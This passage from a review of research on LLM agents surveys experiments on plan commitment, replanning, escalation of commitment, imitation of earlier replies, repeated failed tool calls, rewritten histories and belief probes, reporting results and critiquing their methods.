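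Huang and colleagues used two sets of 100 problems. In Coin Collector, the agent knows which of nine rooms holds a coin but not how the rooms connect. In the other set, modelled on ALFWorld, the agent has to move an object to a particular place in a five-room home. In Coin Collector, they also gave some of the aggressive agents ten statistics about the layouts, which they call a prior. One statistic was that room 2 lies directly east of room 1 in 86% of cases.

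The table shows Coin Collector results for agents that write their action plans directly, averaged over DeepSeek-Flash, Gemini-3-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. A failed attempt usually ends when the environment rejects an action, such as a move in a direction with no connection.

| Agent | Problems solved | Failed attempts per problem | Model calls per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 100% | 0.04 | 4.4 |
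| Aggressive, without priors | 99% | 2.8 | 3.8 |
| Aggressive, with priors | 100% | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Hybrid with priors, model decides | 100% | 1.4 | 2.5 |
| Hybrid with priors, switches after failures | 100% | 1.1 | 2.9 |

Almost every agent solved almost every problem, so the agents differed in how they reached a solution. The aggressive agents needed about 40% fewer model calls than the conservative ones with priors, but only about 13% fewer without priors, where they still failed far more often.

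The household problems included no statistics, but training gives models information about where people tend to keep things. With DeepSeek and Qwen, the aggressive agents made about a third fewer calls than the conservative ones on these problems, again with more failed attempts. Gemini ran on only ten of the problems, and its conservative agent made slightly fewer calls than its aggressive one.

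Huang and colleagues recommend aggressive planning where priors are reliable and failures are easy to undo, such as a wrong click on a familiar website. For a laboratory protocol, they would plan conservatively and accept the extra model calls. This seems sensible, but their experiments may overstate the benefit of planning ahead. They calculated the priors from the test problems themselves, so the priors were always accurate. They also withheld these priors from the conservative agents. A conservative agent that used the priors only to decide which room to explore next might save many calls too.

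The hybrid agents mix the two approaches. One kind starts aggressively and becomes conservative after a set number of failures. With priors, it had fewer failed attempts than the aggressive agent but made 0.3 more calls per problem. The other leaves the choice to the model, and it behaved much like the aggressive agent.

### Priors and stale facts in a written model of the world

Huang and colleagues also tested agents that describe the environment in PDDL, a formal language for planning problems, and leave the planning to conventional software. The description makes an agent's assumptions visible. Aggressive agents that received the priors wrote many of the likely connections into the description without having observed them. Huang and colleagues conclude that the models treat priors "nearly as facts".

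The format explains some of this, because ordinary PDDL makes it hard to express that a connection is only likely. The models also relied more on the statistics with higher percentages. Gemini's mistakes are better evidence of over-reliance. With priors, it made 0.79 failed moves per problem that contradicted information in the task or its observations, up from 0.47 without them. It sometimes put back a likely connection after observing that the connection did not exist. Huang and colleagues did not test inaccurate priors, but an agent that follows accurate priors over its own observations would probably do badly with inaccurate ones.

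DeepSeek's conservative PDDL agent made no risky assumptions about the rooms in Coin Collector, but it still planned from places it had already left. It had 1.59 failed attempts per problem, and 1.52 of them came from a wrong entry for the agent's own location. Typically, the model had copied the starting location instead of updating it, so the entry was stale even though nothing in that world moves except the agent.

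The same problem affected DeepSeek's PDDL hybrid that became cautious after a failure, since it could still plan from the wrong room. It had more failed attempts than either the aggressive or the conservative version.

### Declared and executed plans

These comparisons provide little evidence about commitment if agents do not follow their plans. Oota and colleagues tested whether agents follow plans by having a model write a plan and giving it to an ordinary ReAct agent as text. A rule-based program matched the steps of the plan to the agent's actions. A run passed if the agent carried out every step that the program could check, in the planned order, even if it took other actions in between.

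Most runs failed this test on three of the four benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Runs that followed the plan, range over three models |
|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 22–27% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 12–25% |
| Mind2Web | 28–45% |
| WebArena | 42–68% |

In ALFWorld, agents were less likely to follow longer plans. They followed 37–50% of plans with four or five steps, 5–21% of those with six or seven, and almost none of the longer ones. Some decline is expected, because a longer plan offers more chances to miss a step. If an agent had an 80% chance of carrying out each step, it would complete 33% of five-step plans and 17% of eight-step plans. The actual decline was steeper, and the limit of 24 actions per task may have contributed, since a long plan leaves less room for detours.

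A departure from the plan can be a sensible repair rather than a mistake. A plan written before the agent has seen the house may include looking for a tomato in the fridge. If the agent passes the tomato on the countertop and takes it, the program would still count the skipped step as a departure. The verdicts on individual runs are also uncertain. Two people who judged 100 of the ALFWorld runs agreed on only 71%. After correcting for chance, the program agreed with each of them about as well as they agreed with each other.

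But some departures are plainly failures. In one run, the agent had to heat a tomato and put it in the garbage can. It found the tomato and heated it in the microwave. It then repeatedly opened, closed and used the microwave, heated the tomato a second time, and never went to the garbage can.

Giving the agent a written plan had little effect on success. DeepSeek solved 44.0% of the ALFWorld tasks without a plan and 48.0% with one. On SWE-bench Verified, its success rate fell from 38.4% without a plan to 36.0% with one, and on Mind2Web all three models did slightly worse with a plan.

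Executors that build the plan into the software did much better in ALFWorld. DeepSeek reached 84.0% with the hierarchical executor and 91.8% with search. Because search gets several tries, Oota and colleagues also ran the plain ReAct agent three times and had the same judge choose among the results. This raised its success only to 52.6%, and a perfect choice among the three runs would have given 60.0%. Extra tries therefore explain only a small part of search's gain in ALFWorld, but they explain all of it on SWE-bench Verified, where three ReAct runs with a judge did slightly better than search.

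The executor that enforces a fixed plan is the closest test of whether agents would succeed far more often if they stuck to their plans, and the results were mixed. Compared with giving the same model the plan as text, enforcing the plan raised ALFWorld success by about 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and 1 point for Qwen. Gemma gained 36 points, but it had done very badly in the ReAct loop even without a plan. Most of the improvement that DeepSeek and Qwen showed with the better executors therefore came from other features of those executors, such as splitting up the task or comparing several attempts.

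### Replanning, repair and local edits after a disruption

When an event breaks a plan, an agent has to decide how much of the plan to change. In *Replan, Repair, or Edit?*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave three systems a travel itinerary that the traveller had accepted, then told them that a flight, hotel or attraction was no longer available. The experiment included 500 cases with one disruption and 200 with two or three at once.

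The replanning system uses a language model to extract the traveller's requirements, and a constraint solver then builds a new itinerary from scratch. The repair system is conventional planning software without a language model. It replaces the part of the plan that contains the broken step, and widens the repair only if this fails. In the third system, a language model makes local edits by adding, replacing or deleting items. The table gives the results with Gemini 3.8 Flash for the two systems that use a language model. The figures for how much of the itinerary was kept include only successful revisions.

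| System | Success, one disruption | Itinerary kept | Success, several disruptions | Itinerary kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replanning | 97.0% | 65% | 93.0% | 57% |
| Repair | 96.8% | 93% | 89.0% | 87% |
| Local edits | 87.8% | 93% | 67.0% | 86% |

After one disruption, the replanning system made 6.6 changes on average and the repair system made one. The gap was just as large in the 346 cases that both systems repaired. This fits Tewari's assumption about repair, but the solver had no instruction to preserve anything, so it could drop bookings that were still valid. A solver that penalized each change would presumably keep more of those bookings.

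Local editing did worse when several parts of the plan failed at once. With a flight, a hotel and an attraction all unavailable, local editing with Gemini succeeded in 19 of 50 cases, compared with 46 for replanning and 41 for repair. With DeepSeek as the editor, it succeeded in 32.

Finding small changes sometimes took a lot of computation. After one disruption, the Gemini editor used about 23,500 tokens per case, while the replanning system used about 1,400. The computation term in Tewari's formula, which normally favours repair, would therefore count against this editor. The repair software usually finished in about two seconds, but it reached its five-minute limit in 12 of the 200 cases with several disruptions.

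Yuan and colleagues caution that the systems also differ in the feedback they receive, the options they may consider and their computing budgets. The results therefore compare three particular programs more than three general strategies. All three systems also learned exactly what had become unavailable, so the experiment does not test whether an agent would notice a disruption.

### Escalation of commitment

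An agent may also notice that its plan is failing and still persist. When it persists because of what it has already invested, researchers call this escalation of commitment, which is closely related to the sunk-cost fallacy. In a classic experiment, people escalated most when they had made the original decision themselves.

*Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025) adapted that experiment for o4-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025, in 6,500 trials. The model played a financial executive who gave $10 million to one of two company divisions. It then learned how that division had done over five years and split another $20 million between the two.

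After bad results, the model gave an average of $4.65 million to the division it had originally chosen, and slightly more, $5.18 million, if a predecessor had made the choice. After good results, it gave the chosen division about $14 million in both cases. Being responsible for the first choice thus made the model cut its losses slightly more, which is the opposite of the human pattern. In a separate study, the model acted as an adviser to an executive who wanted to put more money into a failing division. It did not support this plan in any of 500 trials.

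The model behaved differently in two other settings. In the first, two copies of it discussed the decision over three rounds of messages. They escalated in 46.2% of trials when one copy decided and the other only advised, and in 99.2% when they decided jointly as peers. However, the reported figures are inconsistent. The average share of money going to one of the divisions was 0.462 in one group and 0.992 in the other, but the reported overall average is 0.487, which is impossible for two groups of nearly equal size. The result would be a serious warning for groups of agents if it held up, but it needs replication before anyone relies on it.

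In the other setting, the model played an executive who had championed a failing division for more than 20 years. The executive was going through a divorce, had a child's tuition to pay and held stock options that depended on the division. On average, the model gave the division 69% of a $50 million budget. Some of the pressures in the prompt are not about the past. The stock options, for example, give the executive a present financial reason to support the division. The experiment shows that a role can lead the model to favour a failing project, but it does not isolate the effect of earlier investment.

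These trials also make reconsidering easy, because the model receives the bad results along with a direct request to divide new money. An agent in the middle of a task may get this information as one line in a long tool result, and it is prompted only for its next action.

### Scheduled planning and the decision to reconsider

The number of plans an agent writes does not measure how often it reconsiders or changes its mind. When an experimenter sets the planning interval, a new plan does not show that the agent chose to reconsider. An agent required to write a plan every four steps may reconsider and write the same plan again, while an agent that never writes plans can still abandon what it was doing and start on something else.

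An agent on a schedule also writes a new plan whether or not anything has happened. The best replanning interval in Crafter depends on how quickly plans go out of date in that game and how good the model's new plans are. It does not show whether the agent would have noticed that a plan was outdated without being told to write a new one.

Paglieri and colleagues' trained agent comes closer, because it chooses when to write a plan. But the game differs from run to run, and a judge has to decide afterwards whether a new plan was warranted. A more direct test would give an agent the same plan in two histories that differ only in one observation, which undermines the plan in just one of them, and compare the agent's next actions.

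## Experiments that lengthen, shorten or edit the history

An agent's history is text, so researchers can alter it without changing the model or the task. If the agent then acts differently, the alteration is the cause. These experiments can show whether a history makes an agent repeat itself even when its facts and plan are sound.

### Past errors in a task with a fixed plan

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses a task that needs no planning. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns numbers between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. At each turn the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. The words are the plan, and the dictionary holds all the knowledge the model needs. Neither goes out of date, so the model can fail only in execution.

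The researchers tested Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma3 models with 4 to 27 billion, and had them answer without reasoning first. All but the smallest model in each family were nearly perfect on the first turn. But within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having made no errors. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would take 69 turns to fall below 50%.

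Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. The researchers scored only the change from one total to the next, so the drop does not come from counting one wrong total against every later turn. If a model has wrongly reached 60 and the next number is −4, 56 counts as correct.

The decline in accuracy could come from the length of the history or from the mistakes in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's past answers with artificial ones, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was lower than on the first turn even when the history had no errors, which suggests that length contributes to the decline. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose, an effect they call self-conditioning.

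Larger models handled long histories better, but they were no better at handling errors in them. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, but their accuracy also dropped when the history contained mistakes. This may be because language models learn to produce the most likely continuation of a text, and a long list of wrong totals is likely to continue with another wrong total.

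With their trained "thinking" mode on, Qwen3 models were much less affected by earlier errors, and their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even if every earlier answer was wrong. The experiment does not separate three possible explanations: the reasoning did not refer back to those answers, the software removed old reasoning from the history, and reinforcement learning may have taught the models to aim for a correct result instead of a likely continuation. Prompting Gemma3 models to work step by step did not protect them from their earlier errors. Asking models to recheck the total at every turn had mixed results, partly because some made new mistakes while checking.

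Another remedy was a sliding window, which keeps only the most recent turns. Sinha and colleagues found that Gemma3 12B kept going for longer with a smaller window. But this task suits a window unusually well, because the latest total contains everything the model needs from the past. An agent searching a kitchen, by contrast, has to know which cabinets it has already opened, and some of those may have been opened before the window begins.

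To see whether agents have the same problem in more realistic tasks, the researchers read annotated failures from three benchmarks. They estimate that about 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning in ALFWorld, 33% in WebShop (a simulated online shop), and 20% in GAIA (a set of questions for assistants with tools). These figures are weak evidence about the cause, because an agent may repeat a mistake either because it has seen itself make it or because whatever led to the first mistake is still there.

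### Imitation of earlier replies

A history may also keep an agent repeating its earlier behavior when it contains no errors in the ordinary sense. Language models can learn a task from a few worked examples in the prompt, and an agent's history, as a series of situations and responses, looks much like a set of examples. Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* that models imitate their own earlier replies as if somebody had chosen them as good examples, which they call conversational inertia.

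Part of their evidence comes from attention. As a model writes each token (a word or part of a word), it gives every earlier token a weight, which determines how much information it takes from there. The weights add up to one. If a model were copying an old reply word for word, one would expect the tenth token of the new reply to put a lot of weight on the tokens around the tenth position in the old one. Wan and colleagues therefore measure

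D = average over i of [sum over earlier replies r, and positions j within 5 of i, of w(i, r, j)],

where w(i, r, j) is the weight that token i of the new reply gives to token j of reply r. They call this diagonal attention, and calculate it from the last layer of the model.

Diagonal attention made up about 2.1% of the total in Qwen3-8B and 1.5% in Llama 3.1 8B. Qwen3-8B also repeated its last action more often than Llama 3.1 8B did (22% against 17% in a maze, and 28% against 6% in a crafting game). Two models are too few to establish a connection between diagonal attention and repetition. Diagonal attention could also arise harmlessly, for example because an agent writes every reply in the same format. Wan and colleagues do not claim to prove that it causes bad decisions.

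In a more direct maze experiment, they placed an agent at the same position with one of two histories. In one, its last four moves had been left, left, up and up, on the best route to that position. In the other, they had been right, left, right and left. The agent did much worse after the second history. With a window of six rounds, where a round is one observation and the agent's reply, it scored 3.1, even though the original four moves soon dropped out of the window. By then the agent had added similar moves of its own, which could keep the pattern going. When the software periodically cleared all but the latest round, the score was 32.8.

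### Full, windowed, cleared and summarised histories

Wan and colleagues then compared four ways of managing the history across eight environments, including ALFWorld, WebShop, the maze and several puzzles:

- Full: the agent sees all earlier rounds, up to a limit in some environments, such as 50 rounds in ALFWorld.
- Windowed: it sees the last six rounds.
- Cleared: the history grows until it reaches 12 rounds, when the software deletes all but the latest one.
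- Summarised: the software clears the history in the same way, but a model first writes a summary, which the agent keeps.

The table shows average scores before any special training.

| Model | Full | Windowed | Cleared | Summarised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 54.4 | 64.9 | 68.9 | 68.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.3 | 58.6 | 59.2 | 57.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 64.6 | 66.0 | 71.1 | 67.5 |

Every model had its lowest average with the full history. Length probably does not explain the advantage of clearing over a window, because the agent saw about six rounds on average in both cases. But clearing interrupts a run of similar replies more sharply. The summaries did not improve on plain clearing, so Wan and colleagues conclude that summarising helps mainly by removing old text.

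The averages hide large differences between tasks. In the maze, clearing raised Qwen3-8B's score from 39 to 83. Each maze observation includes the agent's position, the goal and the adjacent walls, so the agent needs little memory. GPT-4o-mini did better with the full history than with clearing in ALFWorld (62.0 against 54.5) and WebShop (45.5 against 39.8), where it helps the agent to remember what it has already looked at.

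Tests on 50 ALFWorld tasks also show that a longer history can help or hurt. Wan and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B on each task 16 times with clearing and 16 times with a window. The success rates differed by 30 percentage points or more on ten tasks, and clearing did better on nine of them. Clearing lets the history grow to almost twice the length of the window before deleting anything, which helped with tasks that required inspecting a series of places. But it can also let an agent hold on to a wrong conclusion for longer. In one task, the agent concluded from an unexpected result that the task was impossible, and kept entering "exit" until the software cleared the history.

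A summary can preserve a wrong conclusion even after the evidence for it has been removed. Wan and colleagues tested this on BrowseComp, a set of difficult web research questions. When the agent kept a summary but no recent rounds, it answered before reaching the step limit in 64% of cases, compared with 29% when the software cleared everything without a summary. Only 37% of the early answers were correct with a summary, compared with 56% without one. The gap largely disappeared when the agent also kept the last six rounds. Of the 15 failed runs the researchers examined, ten had summaries that presented uncertain claims as settled, and seven had summaries that left out failed searches.

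An agent may repeat failed searches if they are left out of its history. *DeLoop* (2026) defines a loop as repeating an earlier action and receiving the same observation, and reports that compressing the history makes loops more likely. This result and the seemingly contradictory one from Wan and colleagues can both be right, because the deleted text may contain a pattern that the agent would have imitated, or the only record that it has already tried something. Which effect matters more depends on the task.

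### Training against repetition

Wan and colleagues also trained models to resist the influence of a long history. At the same point in a task, they had the model choose one action with the full history and another with only the last six rounds. They then trained it to prefer the second. They assumed that the action from the shorter history is usually better, so they needed no rewards or expert demonstrations.

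The training uses direct preference optimisation, a standard method for learning from pairs of answers. Let π be the probability that the model being trained gives to an action, and π₀ the probability before training. The method increases the difference

log[π(a_short) / π₀(a_short)] − log[π(a_long) / π₀(a_long)].

It makes the short-history action more likely relative to the long-history one. The model computes both probabilities from the short history, so it can learn only from the difference between the two actions.

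Qwen3-8B's diagonal attention fell by around a tenth after training on about 8,000 pairs. Its average score rose from 54.4 to 59.0 with the full history and from 68.9 to 72.5 with clearing. Llama 3.1 8B gained only 0.6 points with clearing and lost 0.4 with the full history. The trained Qwen3-8B still scored about ten points lower with the full history than the untrained model did with clearing. Either the training removed only part of the imitation, or long histories also hurt performance in other ways.

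*DeLoop* targets loops more directly. It finds loops in the agent's own runs and pairs the repeated action with a later one that broke the loop. In one example, the agent searches the same server again, and the better action marks that server as visited. Training on such pairs reduced loops from 57.3% to 6.1% for Qwen3-8B. This approach doesn't depend on older history being harmful, so it may suit tasks that require a long memory.

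### Repeating a call that has just failed

When a tool call fails, the software normally adds both the call and the error message to the history. The message should discourage the model from making the same call again, but the call itself is now there to copy. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, measured the combined effect in six small models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. The models had to use a simulated office's tools for tasks such as finding contacts and creating calendar events. At each test point, Gumaan fixed one faulty call and calculated

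G = log P(call | history before the failure) − log P(call | history after the failure).

G was negative for all six models, which means that the record of the failure made them more likely to repeat the call. The average was −17.4, or about −1.03 per token, so the odds of each token in the failed call rose by a factor of 2.8. Among four candidate actions, including the correct one, the probability of the failed call rose from 0.06 to 0.54.

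If the models had always chosen the most likely next token, they would have repeated the call exactly in 19% of cases after the failure, not half, and in none before it. The rate after a failure ranged from 43% for the smallest model to zero for two others.

Gumaan then replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement. This separates the effect of having the call in the history from the effect of learning that it failed:

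−G = [log P(after neutral reply) − log P(before)] + [log P(after error) − log P(after neutral reply)].

For the largest model, the first term was 11.7 and the second was 2.2, so the error message made a repeat slightly more likely, perhaps because it named the tool and the faulty argument again. Overall, the presence of the call accounted for 83% of the effect. In a separate test on faulty programs, real error messages discouraged repetition a little, but the program text encouraged it far more strongly. Adding a hint about the correct argument made no measurable difference in the office tasks.

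Gumaan also let one model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, act freely on 24 office tasks. The table shows how often its failed actions exactly repeated an earlier failure.

| What happens after a failed call | Repeats among failed actions | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| History keeps the call and the error | 31% | 42% |
| Same, with an instruction not to repeat | 24% | 58% |
| History keeps only a description of the failure | 16% | 33% |
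| Software deletes the failed step | 80% | 33% |
| History keeps both, software blocks exact repeats | 8% | 42% |

Deleting the failed step led to the most repetition. The model always chose the most likely next token, so the same history produced the same mistake. Random sampling would weaken this effect, but deletion would still remove the agent's only reason to try something else. Less repetition did not lead to more success, because this small model often failed in other ways, such as writing prose instead of a call. The instruction not to repeat raised success without clearly reducing repetition, and Gumaan has no established explanation for this.

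Within each model family, the larger model was less inclined to repeat failed calls, so these results may not carry over to today's leading models. Larger models do still repeat calls, however. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026) found that Gemini-3-Flash repeated at least one call exactly in 30–45% of runs on two sets of questions when it planned one step at a time. It did so in 1.9% and 5.9% of runs when it planned all its calls in advance. This comparison does not isolate the effect of the failed call's wording. An agent that decides again after every result also has more opportunities to repeat itself, and retrying can be sensible if a tool is unreliable.

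### Rewriting an error that remains in the environment

Software that tidies up an agent's history may remove the record of a mistaken action while the action's effects remain in a database. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested the consequences of this in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*.

Their first experiment uses AgentCE-Bench, in which an agent fills the empty slots of a grid, such as a weekly meal plan, after looking up candidates with tools. They froze 319 runs about two-thirds of the way through, after the agent had entered a wrong value and received confirmation that it was recorded. They saved the history and the exact state of the grid, so they could restart from the same point with different histories. Two other models, gpt-5.5 and claude-sonnet-5, continued each run for up to 24 steps.

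In one run, the agent had entered item C1795 in a slot where C4801 belonged. The researchers prepared four versions of each history:

- Unchanged: the history shows the agent entering the wrong item.
- Rewritten: the agent's call and its confirmation now contain the correct item, but the grid still holds the wrong one.
- Truthful note: the history keeps the wrong call, and an added message identifies the mistake, gives the correct item and points out that the grid is still wrong.
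- Neutral note: an added message of the same length contains no useful information.

They measured recovery as the share of the next two or three unfinished or wrong slots that held the correct value at the end. In most runs, these slots included the one with the known error.

| History | Recovery |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 50.1% |
| Neutral note | 50.6% |
| Truthful note | 65.8% |
| Rewritten | 43.7% |

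The truthful note and the rewritten call both show the model the correct item, yet one helped and the other hurt. Measured against their respective controls, the gap between the two effects is

(65.8 − 50.6) − (43.7 − 50.1) = 21.6 percentage points.

Recovery was 6.4 points lower with the rewritten history than with the unchanged one, which shows only the wrong item. If models were simply copying the values they saw, recovery should have been higher with the rewritten history. This result does not rule out every kind of copying, because copying can affect a slot only if the model returns to it. The rewritten history makes the slot look finished, so a model may see no reason to enter anything there.

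That suggests another explanation, in which the model uses the history to work out what remains to be done. The note marks a slot as needing correction, while the rewritten call marks it as done. As this would predict, most of the note's benefit came from the slot it named. But only 2.3 of the 6.4 points lost through rewriting came from the rewritten slot. The other 4.1 came from slots the edit did not mention, and Pakhomov and colleagues have no explanation for that loss.

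A third possibility is that the rewritten history hurts because it is false. The first experiment can't isolate this effect, since the note and the rewritten call differ in more than truth. The note is a user message rather than the model's own action, leaves the wrong item visible, and makes clear that something still needs fixing. Testing truth separately would require a false note and a truthful change to the call.

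A follow-up on the same 319 states provides a partial check. The researchers also corrected the grid in some runs, which made the rewritten history true and the unchanged one false. If rewriting hurt only because it made the history false, it should have stopped hurting in those runs.

| Model | Effect of rewriting, grid still wrong | Effect of rewriting, grid corrected |
|---|---|---|
| claude-sonnet-5 | −5.1 points | +2.2 points (not clearly different from zero) |
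| gpt-5.5 | −6.0 points | −5.5 points |
| gpt-5.6-sol | −11.6 points | −7.5 points |

The results for claude-sonnet-5 fit the explanation, but most of the loss remained for the two GPT models. Something else about the rewritten history seems to have impaired them, even when the history matched the grid.

Pakhomov and colleagues also varied the note. A note with only the correct item raised recovery by 11.7 points over the unchanged history, while the full note raised it by 16.5 points in the same experiment. A warning that the entry was wrong, without the correct item, had no clear effect. This limits the practical value of such notes, because software that manages a history usually doesn't have the correct item.

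The kind of error they studied is common on this benchmark. In 393 of the 1,074 original runs that an agent declared finished, the grid held a wrong value that the agent had entered and received confirmation for. The confirmation showed only that the value had been entered, not that it was correct.

### Receipts that no longer match the database

The second experiment comes closer to testing a stale fact. It uses AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps in which an agent writes Python code to carry out a user's request. Pakhomov and colleagues froze 65 runs, each from a different family of tasks, just after the agent's first successful change to the apps' database, such as creating an email draft. They then restored the database to its state before or after the change. Independently, they kept the original receipt, which reported success, or replaced it with an error message saying that no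 data had changed.

Restoring the earlier database while keeping the original receipt is much like a silent change, because the receipt was true when the agent received it but the draft no longer exists. The table shows how often gpt-5.5 and claude-sonnet-5 then completed the whole task across 1,040 runs.

| State of the database | Success receipt | Failure receipt |
|---|---|---|
| Change absent | 28.5% | 45.4% |
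| Change present | 48.9% | 38.5% |

The success receipt lowered task success by 16.9 points when the change was absent from the database and raised it by 10.4 points when the change was present, a difference of 27.3 points. Results were similar in the two combinations where the receipt matched the database, so reading about a failure was not harmful in itself.

Pakhomov and colleagues repeated the experiment with six more models. The effect of the receipt depended on the database in the same direction for seven of the eight models at the usual 95% confidence level, and for six at the stricter 97.5% level they had set for their main result. gpt-4o-mini was an exception at both levels. It sent the original request again in more than half of its runs, whatever the receipt or the database contained.

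After a success receipt, gpt-5.5 and claude-sonnet-5 sent the same request again in 53% of runs when the change was absent from the database, but in only 10% when it was present. They must therefore have obtained some evidence about the database after the receipt, though often not enough to repair the task.

The opposite mismatch can lead to duplicates. In the 40 task families where the original step had added a new entry, claude-sonnet-5 added an identical second entry in 51% of runs after a false failure receipt, compared with 4% after a true success receipt. gpt-5.5 did so in 19% and 11% of runs, a difference that could be chance, and was about equally likely to resend the original request after either receipt. When the entry was missing, however, gpt-5.5 restored an exact copy in 70% of runs after a failure receipt and 54% after a success receipt, which may explain part of its lower success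 with the false success receipt.

The wording of the receipts could have contributed to these results. The failure receipt explicitly stated that no data had changed, while the success receipt usually only confirmed the action and sometimes included an identifier. Testing receipts with more closely matched content would show how much of the effect depends on whether the receipt is true.

The experiment also does not show how often such mismatches arise. In the original AppWorld runs, all 72 successful changes were in the database, so the researchers had to create the mismatches. They edited only one receipt, whereas compaction may rewrite most of a history at once. They propose testing compaction software in the same way, by letting it rewrite the history of a frozen run and measuring how well an agent completes the task from there.

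## Measurements of beliefs and plans inside the model

When an agent walks past the mug it needs, researchers can't tell from its actions whether it failed to register where the mug is or registered this but failed to act on it. To find out, they interrupt the agent with questions about its situation, or examine the model's hidden states, which are the lists of numbers that each layer calculates for every token.

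### A yes-or-no question as a belief probe

Wang and colleagues take an agent's history at some step and append a question, such as "Is the key currently in the box?" The model gives every possible next token a score, and the score for "yes" minus the score for "no" shows which answer it favours. Some questions attract one answer whatever has happened, so the researchers also ask the question without any history and subtract that difference:

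β = (yes − no, with the history) − (yes − no, without it).

If the true answer is "no", they reverse the sign. The result, A, is positive when the history has moved the model toward the truth and negative when it has moved the model away. Its size is a rough measure of confidence.

In a constructed example, an agent goes to a table with a knife on it, and the question is whether there is a knife on the table. Without any history, "yes" scores 1.0 and "no" scores 2.0, a difference of −1.0. The true answer is "yes", so A equals β.

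| When the question comes | Yes | No | Difference | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the agent goes to the table | 1.5 | 2.6 | −1.1 | −0.1 |
| After it goes, before it sees the result | 0.5 | 4.5 | −4.0 | −3.0 |
| After an observation that lists the knife | 1.5 | 4.0 | −2.5 | −1.5 |

The observation moves the agent toward the truth, but not far enough. The correction for bias can also give misleading results. If the last difference had been −0.5, A would have been +0.5, which counts as a correct belief even though the model would still answer "no".

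Wang and colleagues checked the probe against the agent's next thought in 100 sampled cases. The probe matched 96% of the thoughts that implied "no" and 92% of those that implied "yes".

### Belief inertia

The researchers then probed 100 ALFWorld cases in which an agent trained by imitation or reinforcement learning ignored what it had just observed in its next thought. Before the action, A was close to zero. After the action, but before they saw its result, the agents held a strong and wrong belief. The observation weakened that belief slightly, but A stayed negative. Wang and colleagues call this failure to update "belief inertia".

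Unlike a stale fact, this wrong belief was never true. It is an expectation about an action's result that persists despite contrary evidence. An agent that returns to an empty table and still acts as if the mug were there would likewise need to revise its belief to fit the evidence.

The experiment included only cases where an agent had ignored an observation, so it does not show how common belief inertia is. This selection also makes part of the result unsurprising, because when the next thought is wrong, a probe that nearly always agrees with it will nearly always show a wrong belief after the observation. The more informative finding is that the wrong belief was already there before the observation. But strong wrong expectations might be just as common when agents go on to use the observation, so testing the explanation requires a comparison with those cases.

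A long history does not seem to be the cause of belief inertia, which still appeared in 95% of the cases when only the last two turns were kept.

Another test added a correct description of the environment to the history. A became positive and the agents completed more of the tasks, so they could act on the right facts. However, the description repeats the crucial fact directly before the decision and may include facts that the observation left out. The test shows that a clear restatement helps, but it can't separate the effect of a corrected belief from the effect of better instructions.

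### Estimate, verify and update

Wang and colleagues' remedy, Estimate-Verify-Update, makes the agent keep a short written summary of its situation. At each step, the agent writes what it expected its last action to do, compares this with the observation, rewrites the summary and then chooses an action. The comparison is meant to make any mismatch explicit.

They tested the method in ALFWorld, in VirtualHome (another household simulator) and in ScienceWorld, which simulates school science experiments. DeepSeek V3.2 received the method only as a prompt, while two small Qwen models learned it through imitation or GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. The table shows success rates without and with the method, on tasks in settings the trained models had not seen.

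| Agent | ALFWorld | VirtualHome | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2, ReAct prompt | 47.6 → 49.8% | 12.8 → 13.6% | 57.8 → 60.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, imitation | 20.1 → 33.6% | 8.0 → 25.6% | 11.2 → 24.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, GRPO | 44.0 → 49.3% | 19.4 → 36.9% | 42.9 → 50.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, imitation | 50.7 → 56.7% | 20.0 → 34.4% | 13.7 → 45.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, GRPO | 70.8 → 79.1% | 24.8 → 36.0% | 52.8 → 70.8% |

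The gains for DeepSeek with a ReAct prompt are small, and the 0.8-point gain in VirtualHome is one task out of 125. DeepSeek gained at least four points on every test set when it otherwise acted without writing any thoughts, so part of the benefit probably comes from reasoning at each step. More reasoning alone does not explain the whole benefit, because in ALFWorld a version that reflected several times used more tokens than Estimate-Verify-Update but solved fewer tasks (46.3% compared with 49.8%).

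For the trained models, Estimate-Verify-Update also replaces a long history with a summary, which may itself help. Wang and colleagues compared it with MEM1, which summarises the history but has no estimate or verification step. On unseen ScienceWorld tasks, MEM1 reached 64.9% and Estimate-Verify-Update 70.8%. The GRPO-trained Qwen2.5-3B solved 52.8% without either method. If both methods used that model, summarising could account for about two thirds of Estimate-Verify-Update's 18-point gain.

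The method's design also differs from its description. The agent is supposed to form its expectation before it processes the result, but the observation is already in the prompt when it writes the estimate. A stricter version would have the agent make its prediction before it acts.

### Spoken answers and hidden states

A model may hold information that its answers don't show. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) had Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B play games with hidden information, such as repeated rounds against an opponent with an unknown strategy. They asked the models about the hidden facts and trained linear probes, which predict a fact from a weighted sum of the numbers in a model's hidden state. The probes were more accurate than the models' answers for four of the five facts. Wang and colleagues ask the model a question and calculate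 A from the scores of an answer, so a negative A does not prove that the observation left no trace in the model.

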